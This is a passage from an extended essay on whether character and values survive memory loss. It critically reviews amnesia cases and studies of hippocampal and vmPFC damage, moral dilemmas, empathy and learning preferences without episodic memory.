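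### S.G. and the loss of a passion

Most of the patients described so far also had trouble learning new things. People with focal retrograde amnesia lose memories of their past but learn new information normally or nearly so. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, explain that such patients soon relearn where they were born, what they did for a living and who their relatives are, but often feel detached from these facts, as if they belonged to somebody else.

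S.G., an Italian painter, had a heart attack and cardiac arrest in 2010, when he was 43. At first he could not remember any event of his life, including the births of his daughters. He relearned that he was married with two daughters and that basketball had been his lifelong passion. When researchers asked him about its rules, he knew them all but showed no sign of personal involvement. He described his condition as "being born again, a new me".

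If this is right, S.G. lost his attachment to the sport along with his memories of it, which counts against the idea that what people care about always survives. Clive Wearing could not remember his career either, yet he said he missed being a musician. Perhaps an attachment to a sport depends more on remembered matches and friends than an attachment to music does, or perhaps Wearing's continued playing preserved his. S.G.'s brain had also gone without oxygen, and later scans showed reduced grey matter in the thalamus and several other regions. An injury of that kind might reduce a person's general enthusiasm. It would help to know whether S.G. lost interest in anything he had not forgotten.

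Stendardi and colleagues tested S.G.'s sense of himself less directly. People usually remember a word better if they have just considered whether it describes them. S.G. judged whether some adjectives described him and whether others described Gerry Scotti, a well-known Italian television presenter. About fifteen minutes later, he had to pick out those words from a longer list. Healthy men recognised more of the words they had judged for themselves than of those they had judged for Scotti, as did two patients with brain damage who still remembered their pasts. S.G. did not, and he was also less certain than the healthy men about which traits he had.

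Losing the past can leave a person unsure of what he is like, although Cochrane and W.J. described themselves consistently. But a person can be unsure of his traits and still have them. Klein distinguishes the feeling of being the same person from the evidence that one is, and S.G.'s remark about a new self concerns that feeling. His wife and daughters would be better able to tell whether he had become less patient or less truthful.

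Nor did he go back to anything. Basketball had been his passion all his life, so no earlier S.G. was indifferent to it.

### Memory loss after stress

Doctors diagnose dissociative amnesia when people cannot recall their own past, usually after severe stress, and brain damage does not explain the loss. Markowitsch (2013) argues in *Memory and Self* that these patients show particularly well how memory and the self are connected. They seem to offer a cleaner test than Cochrane does, because they have no frontal injury that could have changed their personalities.

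The German patient NN, one of the best-known cases, left home one morning in the 1990s to buy bread rolls and instead cycled along the Rhine for days, no longer knowing who he was. He did not recover his memories of his earlier life. According to accounts of the case, his asthma also disappeared, he put on weight, and he lost his enthusiasm for driving.

These changes show that someone can lose long-standing habits without a visible brain injury, but not that forgetting caused the loss. If NN was under so much strain that he rode away from his life, the strain or the escape could have altered his eating and breathing even if he had remembered everything. He may even have stopped enjoying driving before he lost his memory. These habits are also not moral ones, so he could have lost them and remained just as honest.

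Another problem is that the lost memories may still exist. Markowitsch writes that stress can leave memories blocked, or unavailable to conscious recall. In that respect NN resembles W.J. more than Cochrane, whose hippocampi were largely destroyed. If NN's dispositions had stayed exactly the same, blocked memories might have been supporting them.

It can also be hard to know whether a patient has really forgotten. Clinicians sometimes use memory tests that look hard but are very easy, so that someone who is faking will do suspiciously badly. Markowitsch notes that patients who simply make little effort do just as badly. This is no reason to suspect NN in particular, but a person who wants to be free of an old life has a motive for saying he is no longer the man who led it, and he may sincerely believe it.

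The case of Pierdante Piccioni, an Italian physician, is the closest to that of the man of fifty who loses twenty years. After a car crash in 2013, he woke up in hospital believing it was 2001. He had lost twelve years of memories, and the sons he remembered as young were grown men. He eventually returned to medicine, and he says he became a kinder person. His amnesia followed a head injury, so it may not be dissociative, and the injury itself could have affected his temperament.

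If Piccioni did become kinder, he may have gone back to being the man he was in 2001, provided the next twelve years had hardened him. We would expect this if character goes back with the memories. But Piccioni has also said he learned from his old emails and from colleagues that he had been a harsh boss. He could have disliked what he learned and decided to behave better, in which case his kindness was a response to new information. He had also spent months as a patient, depending on other people, which might make any doctor gentler.

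Piccioni's own testimony cannot show which of these explanations is right. He does not remember the harsh years and knows of them only from documents and other people, so he can't compare them with the present from memory. People who survive a catastrophe also often say that it improved them. K.R. was sincere too, and her relatives knew that she was wrong. Piccioni's case lacks the comparison that Tulving made for Cochrane, in which someone else rated the patient as he had been and as he now was. Piccioni's wife and his older colleagues could rate him as he was in 2001, in 2013 and today. If he has gone back, the ratings for 2001 and today should match closely, even on faults that he had in 2001 and later outgrew. If he has only resolved to be kinder, there is no reason for those faults to return.

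None of the lesion cases shows this kind of return. Cochrane's mother was asked about it directly, and she described a personality he had never had before. D.A. stayed much as he was. W.J. described herself as the person she had become at university, although she could recall only the years before it. There were few observers, and they mostly recorded temperament, so they could have missed a partial return. But if character regularly went back with the memories, the families of people with severe retrograde amnesia should often recognise the person they knew years before.

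## Patients with hippocampal damage judging moral dilemmas

Moral judgment is easier to test than temperament or conduct, because a researcher can put the same question to a patient and to a healthy person of the same age. The question is usually a sacrificial dilemma, a short story in which someone can save several people only by harming one. Accepting the sacrifice is called utilitarian, because utilitarians judge an act by its consequences, while refusing it is called deontological, because deontologists think some acts are wrong even if they do good.

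Patients with amnesia answer most moral questions much as anyone else would, which suggests that people don't answer them by consulting memories of their own lives. But in two studies, these patients refused to sacrifice one person to save others more often than healthy people did, which could mean that their values had changed.

### Five men and fifty scenarios

Cornelia McCormick and three colleagues published the first of these two studies, *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, in 2016. Their patients were five men aged 27 to 70 whose hippocampus had shrunk on both sides after limbic encephalitis, an inflammation caused in their case by the immune system. On average, the left hippocampus was about 17 per cent smaller than in healthy men, and the right about 12 per cent. Scans showed no significant loss of tissue elsewhere, and the amygdala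 was normal in size.

These men had poor memories of their past, but they had not lost them as completely as Cochrane had. When they described events from their lives, they gave an average of 33 details specific to the event, while healthy people gave 51.

Eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence took the same test. Each man read 50 scenarios on a screen, each ending with a question about whether he would do a certain thing for a certain purpose. Some scenarios involved no moral choice, only a decision such as whether to steer a harvester towards the larger crop of turnips. The impersonal moral scenarios included one about whether to keep the cash from a rich stranger's lost wallet. Others involved doing something terrible for a selfish reason, such as leaving an injured hiker by the road because his blood would ruin the car's leather seats.

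The remaining thirteen were the hard cases, and in most of them participants had to say whether they would personally kill someone to save others. In one, an explosion has left a submarine under an iceberg with too little oxygen for the whole crew to reach the surface. An injured crewman is bleeding to death and cannot be saved. The captain can save the others only by shooting him now.

| Type of scenario | Number | "Yes" answers, patients | "Yes" answers, healthy men |
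|---|---|---|---|
| No moral content | 18 | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Impersonal | 11 | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Personal, with a selfish motive | 8 | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Personal, hard cases | 13 | 33.8% | 65.0% |

The two groups differed reliably only on the hard cases. The patients did not treat killing as absolutely forbidden, since they approved roughly four of the thirteen sacrifices, but the healthy men approved about eight. None of the patients would abandon the hiker or do anything else on the selfish list, so they evidently understood the stories and could remember them long enough to answer.

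### What the patients said and felt

After the test, the researchers asked the men how they had decided. The healthy men said they had first thought how terrible it would be to kill someone and had then considered the lives they would save. As the test went on, they also worked out rules, for example that a sacrifice was excusable if the victim was a fatally wounded soldier, or if the person deciding was an elected leader responsible for others. The patients reported no such rules and went by a gut feeling about each case. The healthy men usually pictured the hard cases vividly, while most of the patients pictured them in no more detail than the rest.

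The men gave these answers after finishing all fifty scenarios, and their recall was poor, so a patient who had pictured the submarine clearly might have forgotten doing so. Memory loss could also explain the missing rules more directly, because it is hard to develop a consistent policy over fifty cases without remembering earlier decisions.

The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a rough measure of emotional arousal. Both groups reacted more strongly to the hard cases than to the scenarios without moral content, but the patients reacted more strongly than the healthy men to all four types. McCormick and her co-authors concluded that the dilemmas had caused unusually strong emotion in the patients. They based this partly on the normal bodily responses of earlier patients with hippocampal damage.

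The numbers fit at least as well with the possibility that the patients were tense throughout the test, perhaps because they knew that their memories were bad. Their average response to scenarios like the one about turnips was higher than the healthy men's average response to any type of scenario, including the killings, and the gap between the groups was not reliably larger in the hard cases. General tension could have made the patients more likely to refuse even if they felt no special horror of killing.

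A close relative of each patient rated his personality before the illness and now. The relatives had known the men for an average of 32 years. The largest change on the seven-point scales was a 2.4-point rise in how easily the men became overwhelmed. The relatives also rated them as more dependent on others, more withdrawn, and lower in stamina and initiative. Irritability had barely changed. The patients themselves most often said they had become more emotional and more nervous in company.

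The ratings show that these men had changed in ways their families noticed. But the scales were designed for people with vmPFC damage and cover emotion, self-control and social behaviour more than honesty or kindness. McCormick's team also thought that insensitivity and impulsivity might have increased, because on those scales the five men did not differ reliably from seven people with vmPFC damage. A real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small, so this is weak evidence that the men had become less considerate.

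### Picturing the outcome

McCormick and her co-authors base their explanation on the dual-process theory of moral judgment, in which a sacrificial dilemma sets an emotional aversion to harming someone against slower reasoning about the consequences. They suggest that healthy people overcome the aversion partly by picturing the future in which the crew survives. Patients with hippocampal damage have trouble constructing scenes, so on this account the good outcome influences them less and the aversion determines their judgment.

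Each scenario stated what would happen, so the patients did not have to predict anything. A patient who read the submarine story knew that the crew would live if he fired. But he may have lacked a vivid sense of that outcome, much as someone can read the number of deaths in an earthquake without being moved. The proposal is that knowing the outcome is not enough to outweigh a strong feeling.

Other evidence supports the part about aversion. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes work by Moretto and colleagues, in which healthy people whose skin responded more strongly to such dilemmas were less likely to endorse the harm. The part about imagery has weaker support. Earlier research on healthy people had linked visual imagery to refusing the sacrifice, presumably because they pictured the victim. McCormick's team acknowledge that poor imagery could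 therefore have made the patients more utilitarian. Because the theory could have explained either result, the patients' actual judgments support it less strongly. The later review by McCormick and colleagues also cites researchers who dispute that hippocampal damage prevents people from imagining the future.

A direct test would show the patients pictures of the outcome and keep them on screen while they decide. McCormick and her co-authors propose something like this. If the patients then answered as healthy men do, poor imagery would be a good explanation of their earlier refusals.

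### The contrast with vmPFC damage

McCormick's team chose these scenarios because people with vmPFC damage had already answered them. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues compared six people who had suffered such damage as adults with twelve healthy people and twelve with damage elsewhere in the brain. All three groups gave similar answers to the impersonal scenarios, and every person with vmPFC damage rejected every selfish act. But in the thirteen hard cases, the vmPFC group's odds of approving the sacrifice were 4.7 times those of the healthy participants, and the group approved more often than either comparison group in every case.

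All six patients had weak skin responses to emotionally charged pictures. A neuropsychologist who did not know the study's hypotheses rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt in their own lives. Earlier work suggests that people with such damage still know the ordinary rules about harming others. Koenigs and colleagues concluded that their patients lacked the usual emotional reaction and relied instead on explicit rules, including the rule that it is better to save more people.

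People with vmPFC damage also have difficulty imagining scenes, as McCormick's patients do. McCormick and her co-authors therefore suggest that people with vmPFC damage have lost both the vivid picture of the harm and the aversion to it, and judge only by the number of survivors. An experiment by Liane Young fits this emphasis on results. Participants with vmPFC damage read about failed attempts to harm someone and understood what the attacker intended, yet they judged the attempts more permissible than accidental harm. Young told MIT News that they can judge a murder attempt permissible "because no harm was done".

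People with vmPFC damage still seem to act on emotion in some situations. Koenigs and colleagues mention that these patients rejected unfair offers unusually often in the Ultimatum Game, in which a player can accept a share of some money or reject it so that nobody gets anything. They apparently rejected the offers out of anger, even though this cost them money. They seem to have weak feelings for other people but strong anger on their own behalf.

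McCormick's paper calls patients with hippocampal damage and patients with vmPFC damage strikingly opposite, and directly compares their approval rates of 33.8 and 70.5 per cent. But the vmPFC patients came from a separate study in Iowa by Koenigs and colleagues, and the healthy participants in the two studies also differed. McCormick's healthy men approved 65.0 per cent, almost as many as the vmPFC patients. The odds that Koenigs and colleagues report imply that their healthy participants approved only about a third, close to the rate for McCormick's patients.

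The samples differed in several ways that might explain this. For example, McCormick's participants were all men living in Britain, while half of the Iowan patients were women. Her comparison of patients with healthy men from the same study is still sound, and so is the comparison in Iowa. But approving a third of these sacrifices does not make a person abnormal, and a high approval rate alone does not indicate brain damage.

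### Where the amnesia studies conflict

*Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* (Craver, Keven and colleagues, 2016) did not find the deontological bias towards refusing in its amnesic patients. McCormick and her co-authors suggest two reasons. First, Craver's participants had to say what was morally acceptable, while McCormick's had to say what they would do, which might arouse more emotion. Second, Craver's patients had damage beyond the hippocampus, perhaps including the amygdala.

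The second of the two studies that found more refusals helps to decide between these reasons. In *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021) asked patients with medial temporal lobe damage whether harmful acts were morally acceptable, framing the question personally in one condition and abstractly in the other. They expected the patients to differ from healthy people only under the personal framing, because it should lead people to imagine the situation. The framing made no difference to either group. The patients were less willing than healthy people to accept the harmful acts and rated them as more emotionally intense.

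The wording probably does not explain Craver's result, since these patients were judging what was acceptable and still tended to refuse. The site of the damage is a more likely explanation. One of Verfaellie's patients did not share the others' reluctance to accept the sacrifice, and that patient's injury extended into the amygdala on both sides. If the amygdala contributes to this reluctance, losing it might cancel the effect of losing the hippocampus.

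One patient is limited evidence, and another study found the opposite effect. Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022), in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, found that damage to the basolateral part of the amygdala made people less utilitarian. Perhaps damage to the whole amygdala removes the aversion, while damage to the basolateral part alone leaves it intact and disrupts how people weigh results. Testing this would require patients with precisely mapped injuries, who are rare.

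Cochrane's answers also fit poorly with the theory about imagery. He had lost far more of his hippocampi than McCormick's patients had, so by that account his poor imagery should have made him refuse nearly every time. Yet he consistently favoured the good of the many, perhaps because his frontal injuries, like vmPFC damage, had the opposite effect.

Amnesia can also accompany unusually lenient moral judgments. Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe memory disorder that results from a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. Vlot, Postma and Oudman (2023), in *When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?*, asked 20 patients and 20 healthy people about 20 everyday acts, such as jumping a queue or taking the last seat on a crowded bus. The patients said they would do about five of them, and the healthy people about two. The patients also judged the acts less wrong than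 the healthy people did when they imagined themselves or a friend doing them. When they imagined a stranger, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Korsakoff's syndrome often damages self-control as well as memory, so amnesia may not be the cause of these patients' leniency. The leniency may also have begun before the illness. Patients who reported more crimes and other offences from before their illness were much more likely to say that they would do the things on the list. If their reports are right, some of these patients were already careless about rules before the illness and remained so after losing much of their memory, which would be evidence that bad dispositions, too, can outlast memory. But the patients were describing their own pasts, and their diagnosis includes confabulation, the sincere reporting of things that did not happen.

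### Judging a stranger by one deed

Besides deciding what someone should do in a dilemma, people have to decide what to think of others and change their minds when they learn something new. Croft, Duff and colleagues (2010), in *Detestable or marvelous?*, had patients judge the moral character of strangers, then showed them scenarios in which those strangers did something good, bad or neutral, and asked them to judge again.

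People with vmPFC damage changed their judgments the least. Patients with hippocampal damage changed theirs the most, and often rated a stranger as very good or very bad after a single deed. They still distinguished good conduct from bad and cared enough about the difference to let it affect their opinions, but they concluded too much from one act.

According to *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, patients with hippocampal damage give too much weight to the present event because they cannot draw on other experiences. For example, a healthy person who sees a stranger snap at a waiter might make allowances after remembering decent friends who have done the same, while a patient who cannot recall such occasions would have less reason to be lenient.

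Croft and McCormick both found strong reactions to wrongdoing. But the judgments of Croft's patients also changed a lot after good deeds, which an overwhelming aversion to harm would not produce. Giving too much weight to whatever is most immediate would explain both results. In the submarine story, the killing is most immediate and the rescue comes later. On this account, hippocampal damage would make people quicker to praise as well as to blame, and need not have made anyone's morality stricter.

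### Empathy

The families of some amnesic patients told researchers in Iowa that the patients had become worse at understanding other people's feelings and less ready to show compassion or offer help, although strong feelings about harm might suggest unusual sensitivity to others. Beadle, Tranel and colleagues (2013) followed up these reports in *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia*, studying three patients and three healthy people of similar age and education.

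On a questionnaire about seeing things from another person's point of view, the patients averaged 14.7 out of 28 and the healthy participants 22.0. The difference in compassion scores was smaller, at 20.3 against 23.0. Beadle and colleagues then used two procedures designed to arouse empathy. The healthy participants reported more empathy afterwards and became more helpful, but the patients showed neither change. The researchers call these results preliminary.

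The patients' questionnaire scores are less worrying when compared with published norms. One patient scored almost exactly average at taking another person's point of view, one scored slightly below average and one scored well below. All three healthy participants scored about a standard deviation above average, so part of the gap between the groups came from an unusually empathetic comparison group. However, the norms came from young adults, and the patients were in their forties and fifties.

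Relatives of two patients filled in the same questionnaires about them. One woman gave herself 16 for taking another person's point of view, but her relative gave her 7, so it would be unwise to rely on her own account, as with K.R. The other patient gave himself 19 for compassion, but his relative gave him 25, as high as any healthy participant's score. The same relative gave him a low score on another questionnaire that measured empathy in general. A person may often fail to work out what others are feeling but still care about them when he knows.

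Poor imagination may explain why the patients did not become more helpful. Gaesser, Hirschfeld-Kroen and colleagues (2019), in *A role for the medial temporal lobe subsystem in guiding prosociality*, asked healthy people to imagine or remember helping someone in need. Both made them more willing to help, and activity in a network that includes the medial temporal lobes predicted the size of the increase. Imagining or remembering would have less effect on amnesic patients, who could then help less often without caring any less.

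This explanation would also reconcile the findings from the Iowan patients with those from McCormick's. A scenario in which a patient must decide whether to shoot a crewman describes the harm and makes him responsible for it. To respond to someone else's trouble, he may have to imagine what that person is going through. Hippocampal damage could weaken that response while leaving his reaction to the shooting scenario intact.

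Other studies have found less impairment. *EEG and fMRI evidence for autobiographical memory reactivation in empathy* (2021) summarises the few that exist and concludes that amnesia impairs the understanding of other people's minds only mildly or not at all. It also warns against inferring that memories are irrelevant to empathy, because patients may still draw on older experiences as general knowledge, or without being aware of it.

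### Holding a value and applying it

Holding a value means at least being disposed to treat something as a reason for acting. Someone who values human life counts a death as a reason against an act and a rescue as a reason for it. To apply that value, she also has to understand what each act would do and keep it in mind while she decides. She can fail at this and still hold the value, just as a doctor who misreads a chart and prescribes the wrong drug still cares about her patient.

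McCormick's patients seem to have held the same values as healthy people. They would have had no reason to stop for the bleeding hiker if they no longer minded harm, or to approve any of the sacrifices if they no longer cared how many people survive. They gave both concerns some weight, but differed from the healthy men in how often one outweighed the other.

But priorities are part of a person's values. If two friends both care about honesty and kindness, but one always lies to spare people's feelings and the other never does, we would ordinarily say their values differ. So although the patients still cared about both things, it also matters why aversion to harm outweighed the other concern more often.

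The illness may have changed the patients' priorities, or it may have left them intact but made the good outcome seem less real, so that it counted for less. The patients' own explanations favour the second possibility, because none of them said that he had come to think the number of people saved matters less. Their refusals also don't show that they had adopted a rule against killing, since they may have gone by gut feeling. As *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* points out, an answer to a dilemma can agree with a philosophical position without that position having caused it.

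Hippocampal damage may also affect choices unrelated to morality. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* reports experiments with healthy people and amnesic patients on simple choices between familiar things. If the hippocampus helps people choose between things whose value to them is already settled, patients may choose differently even though what they want hasn't changed.

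There is a stronger case that vmPFC damage changes a person's values. People with this damage know that harming others is wrong and reject harm that has no justification, but most of those Koenigs and colleagues tested had largely lost guilt and empathy. If holding a value includes being troubled when one acts against it, they had lost part of what holding a value involves. McCormick's patients with hippocampal damage had not lost this and were, if anything, more troubled than other people.

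The patients' moral character may still have changed somewhat, because character includes dispositions to feel, and their families found them more easily overwhelmed. How this affected their conduct is unknown, since refusing to shoot an imaginary crewman had no consequences for them. Alfeo, Taurisano and colleagues (2026), in *Moral decision-making in real and sacrificial contexts*, have begun to compare sacrificial dilemmas with more realistic moral choices in people with mild cognitive impairment, though the realistic choices are also hypothetical.

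Nobody tested the five men on moral dilemmas before they fell ill, so their earlier priorities are unknown. At present it is more likely that their values were the same but their sense of the outcome was weaker, because this explains their answers without supposing that they had stopped caring about anything. The experiment with pictures could overturn that conclusion. If the men could see the rest of the crew reaching the surface alive and still refused as often, poor foresight would no longer be a good explanation, and a change in their priorities would be much more plausible.

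## Amnesic patients who acquire likes and dislikes they cannot explain

The men who judged the submarine dilemma, like Molaison, Cochrane and the others, had acquired their values while their memories still worked. Their cases can show that a disposition survives the loss of the memories behind it, but not that it could have formed without them. Perhaps a child has to remember a lesson for the first few months, until it becomes a habit. To find out, researchers have to give someone with severe anterograde amnesia a new experience, wait until he has forgotten it, and see whether it has changed what he likes or does.

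### A pin and two photographs

Early in the twentieth century, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin in his hand and pricked an amnesic woman with it as they shook hands. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* reports that she was later reluctant to shake his hand, although she had no specific memory of the pinprick.

This case involved one patient and one pinprick, and her hippocampal damage is only presumed. Knowing whether she also held back from other people's hands would help show whether she had become wary of handshakes in general or only of Claparède. Either way, she had learned to protect herself, which people without morals can also do.

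Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985), in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, studied likes as well as dislikes. They compared people with Korsakoff's syndrome with two control groups, one of alcoholics and one of non-alcoholics. They played everyone some unfamiliar melodies, then five minutes later played these again along with new ones and asked which people preferred. Having heard a melody before increased the patients' liking for it as much as the controls', but the patients were much worse at recognising which melodies they had heard.

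The same people then saw photographs of two men with invented biographies. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* describes one man as having done noble things, such as saving someone's life, and the other as having done things like abusing his wife. About twenty days later, the patients could recall almost nothing of either biography, yet 78 per cent of them preferred the good man, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

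Familiarity might explain the melody result, but it cannot easily explain this one, because the patients had seen both men. What they learned about the men must have affected their opinions. The effect was weaker than in the controls, who rated the two men more extremely. The researchers also questioned the patients at three points between two hours and twenty days, so having already given an opinion may have influenced some patients.

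Korsakoff's syndrome mainly damages structures deep in the middle of the brain, so the experiment does not show what a person can learn without a hippocampus. The patients may also have kept a little factual memory, such as a vague idea that one of the men was violent.

### Boswell

Neither doubt applies to the patient called Boswell in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence* (Tranel and Damasio, 1993). He had damage to the entire medial temporal lobe on both sides, including the hippocampus and amygdala, and to connected areas at the front of the temporal lobes and in the middle of the frontal lobes. He had severe difficulty learning facts of every kind, including faces. Yet he learned, without being aware of it, to associate people he had never met before with the pleasant or unpleasant feelings they displayed.

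Tranel and Damasio conclude that this kind of learning does not require the hippocampus, the amygdala or the areas Boswell had lost at the front of the temporal lobes. They add that only a patient like him could demonstrate this, because people who retain some factual memory will use it when they respond. His case is enough to show that the hippocampus is not necessary, but not how well others would learn.

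This makes some of the evidence about Molaison harder to interpret. The researchers who studied him treated him kindly for decades. If he could learn as Boswell did, some of his warmth towards them may have been new rather than a trait that survived from before 1953.

### Sadness after the film is forgotten

For an experience to influence a choice after the memory of it has gone, something else has to remain, possibly the feeling it caused. *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* (Feinstein, Duff and Tranel, 2010) tested whether such feelings outlast the memory in patients whose severe amnesia came from damage confined to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain.

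*Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*, in Scientific American, describes five amnesic patients who watched sad film clips one day, including the funeral in *Steel Magnolias*, and funny clips on another. Five to ten minutes after the clips ended, the patients remembered few or no details, but they still felt sad or happy after 20 to 30 minutes. *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease* (Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel, 2014) later reported much the same in 17 people with Alzheimer's disease, some of whom stayed sad for more than half an hour without recalling the film.

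Half an hour of sadness is a mood rather than a disposition. A feeling would leave a disposition only if it became attached to something, such as a face, so that seeing the face again brought the feeling back. The patients who watched the films were not tested for this, but Boswell was.

### Liking what one has chosen

Boswell and the Korsakoff patients were reacting to other people. In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) asked whether people's preferences can also change because of something they themselves did and then forgot.

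When people choose between two things they like about equally, they usually rate the chosen one higher afterwards and the rejected one lower. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their attitudes, and they relieve the discomfort by changing their attitudes. This seems to require them to remember the choice.

Lieberman and colleagues tested twelve amnesic patients, six with medial temporal damage and six with Korsakoff's syndrome, along with twelve healthy people of similar age and education. Participants ranked fifteen art prints from most to least liked, named cities for three minutes, and then said which of two pairs of prints they would rather hang at home. One pair contained the prints they had ranked fourth and tenth, and the other contained those they had ranked sixth and twelfth. They then named more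 cities and ranked all fifteen prints again.

The gap between the chosen and rejected prints widened by 2.33 places among the patients and by 1.98 among the healthy people. At the end, the researchers asked which prints had been in the chosen pair. Of the prints they correctly identified as part of the choice, the healthy people classified 91 per cent correctly as chosen or rejected. The patients classified 44 per cent correctly, no better than guessing.

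The researchers acknowledged that the patients might have changed their minds as they chose, while they still knew what they were doing. Even so, the new preference would have outlasted the memory of its cause. In a second experiment, Harvard students chose and re-ranked the prints while counting tones, and their preferences shifted as much as those of students who could concentrate.

### The statistical objection

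In 2010 Chen and Risen showed that this kind of experiment can seem to find a change of preference when none has occurred. Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017) explain in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* that this happens because ratings are imprecise and a choice gives further information about what someone already preferred.

For example, a man rates both Rome and Lisbon 6 out of 10 as holiday destinations. If he rated them many times, Rome would average 7 and Lisbon 5, but today he happened to rate Rome a little low and Lisbon a little high. If he is offered a choice between them, he will probably take Rome. When he rates them again, his answers will probably be closer to 7 and 5. The gap between his ratings will have grown by about two points, even though he likes both cities as much as before.

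Lieberman and colleagues also looked at a second set of prints, in the same ranks as the chosen and rejected ones, and found that these had hardly moved. This comparison does not answer the objection, because the participants had not chosen between these prints and so had not revealed which ones they really preferred.

A better control is to have people rate everything twice before they choose. If the gap between the items they later choose and those they reject widens from the first rating to the second, the choice cannot be the cause, because it has not happened yet. There is evidence of a real change only if the gap widens more in the usual order, where people rate, choose and then rate again.

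Chammat and colleagues used this control with twelve patients who had mild cognitive impairment and poor memory. The patients rated holiday destinations, chose between pairs of them, and later tried to recall what they had chosen. When they made the choice after the first rating and before the second, the gap between the ratings of chosen and rejected destinations widened a great deal, as it had in 2001. But for choices the patients had forgotten, the gap widened just as much when they gave both ratings before choosing. The choice itself had an effect only when the patients remembered it, as was also true of healthy people. Chammat and colleagues concluded that a choice changes preferences only through episodic memory.

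People who think that preferences can shift without memory can point to a few experiments in which participants chose blindly, so their choices could not reveal what they already liked. The researchers still reported a shift. Chammat and colleagues answer that the results from infants and monkeys are hard to interpret, and that in one study of adults only the chosen items changed significantly. People who hold this view can also point to a study that used the new control and found an effect two and a half years later, though the delay between choosing and rating was much longer in one condition than in the other.

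Chammat's team counted a choice as remembered if the patient correctly said what had happened to both destinations in the pair. The patients did this for 26.8 per cent of pairs, when guessing would have given 25 per cent, so many of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, counting a choice as remembered only if the patient also had a sense of remembering it, and got the same result.

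This helps, but it may not be enough. A patient might come to like Rome more because he chose it, and then forget the choice. Asked later whether he had chosen Rome, he might say yes because he liked it, and liking it might even make him feel that he remembered choosing it. The researchers would then count the choice as remembered, even though he had forgotten it and kept only the preference.

The 2001 result is weak evidence on its own, and it remains unclear whether a forgotten choice can alter a preference. The objection does not apply to Boswell, or to the experiment with the two photographs, where the researchers decided in advance which man was good and did not use the patients' choices to sort the photographs. So the evidence that a liking can form without episodic memory is stronger than the evidence that a forgotten choice can change one.

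### Voting for a forgotten candidate

Coronel and colleagues (2012), in *Remembering and Voting*, asked four patients with anterograde amnesia to judge fictitious political candidates, which is more complicated than judging a pleasant face. They first surveyed the patients about their political views, then showed them photographs of the candidates together with each candidate's positions on important issues. One candidate was always closer than the others to the patient's own views. After a distracting task, the patients voted.

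Amnesic patients in one voting study could neither recall the candidates' positions nor recognise which candidate held them, but they consistently voted for the candidate whose views matched their own. *Voting without Remembering* (Coronel, AJPS, 2014) suggests that they had forgotten the positions but kept their emotional responses to them. A patient who read that a candidate shared his view on taxes would have felt a little warmer towards her, and that feeling would have remained after he forgot her position. Healthy people often form impressions this way too, updating their opinion of someone as they learn about them and then forgetting the details.

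The patients' political views were old, and they could still state them. In the experiment, they acquired a new preference that agreed with those views. Old values can therefore shape new attachments that a person cannot explain. For example, Wearing might come to trust a new carer because the carer was gentle with other people, without ever knowing the reason.

The study does not show that anyone can acquire a political view in this way. It also included only four people, and they were not voting in a real election.

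### How people learn what they like without remembering

These findings make sense if the brain stores the value of things separately from memories of the events that gave them value. Suppose a patient's liking for a new nurse starts at 0, which is neutral, on a scale that goes up to 10, and each kind visit closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 10. His liking rises to 2 after one visit, 3.6 after two and about 4.9 after three. He will still feel that warmth the next time he sees her, even if he remembers none of the visits, because each visit raised his liking at the time.

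The figures are invented, but many models of learning work on this principle. Researchers usually attribute such learning to the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain. For emotional learning, *Emotion-based learning* proposes a network that links emotional systems below the cortex with the prefrontal cortex, often through the vmPFC. This would fit *Detestable or marvelous?*, in which people with vmPFC damage changed their opinions of strangers least after learning what the strangers had done. Someone with such damage might remember that a man beat his wife without coming to dislike him much, which is the reverse of what Johnson's patients showed.

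However, Palombo, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal contributions to value-based learning*, combined brain scans with tests of amnesic patients and found that the hippocampus also plays a part in learning what things are worth. Boswell's case shows that some learning of this kind is possible without it, but not that such learning is normal.

This way of learning can be slow, because each visit from the nurse changes the patient's liking only a little, and a single unkind visit may not undo many kind ones. A strong enough experience, such as the prick of Claparède's pin, can work much faster. A healthy person can also learn quickly from ordinary events by remembering them and thinking about what they mean. If a friend tells him that the nurse was rude to somebody else, he can change his mind about her at once and remember why the next day.

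Such likes and dislikes are also hard to change with reasons. Claparède could have promised his patient that he would never hide a pin in his hand again. This would have reassured someone who knew that a pin was the problem, but she did not. A few painless handshakes would probably have helped more. Researchers could also tell Korsakoff patients, twenty days after they saw the two photographs, that somebody had accidentally swapped the biographies. The controls would know which opinions to reverse. The patients might agree that there had been a mistake but still prefer the same man, because they could not tell that the mistake had caused their preference.

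People who cannot recall why they like something cannot check whether the reason was a good one, and they may not notice that anything is missing. Lieberman and colleagues suggest that an attitude acquired without awareness may feel like a true perception of the world. To the patient, the man in the photograph just looks kind. If asked why, the patient could invent a reason and sincerely believe it. Anyone whose values come from forgotten lessons faces this danger, including people with healthy memories, who recall almost nothing of their earliest years.

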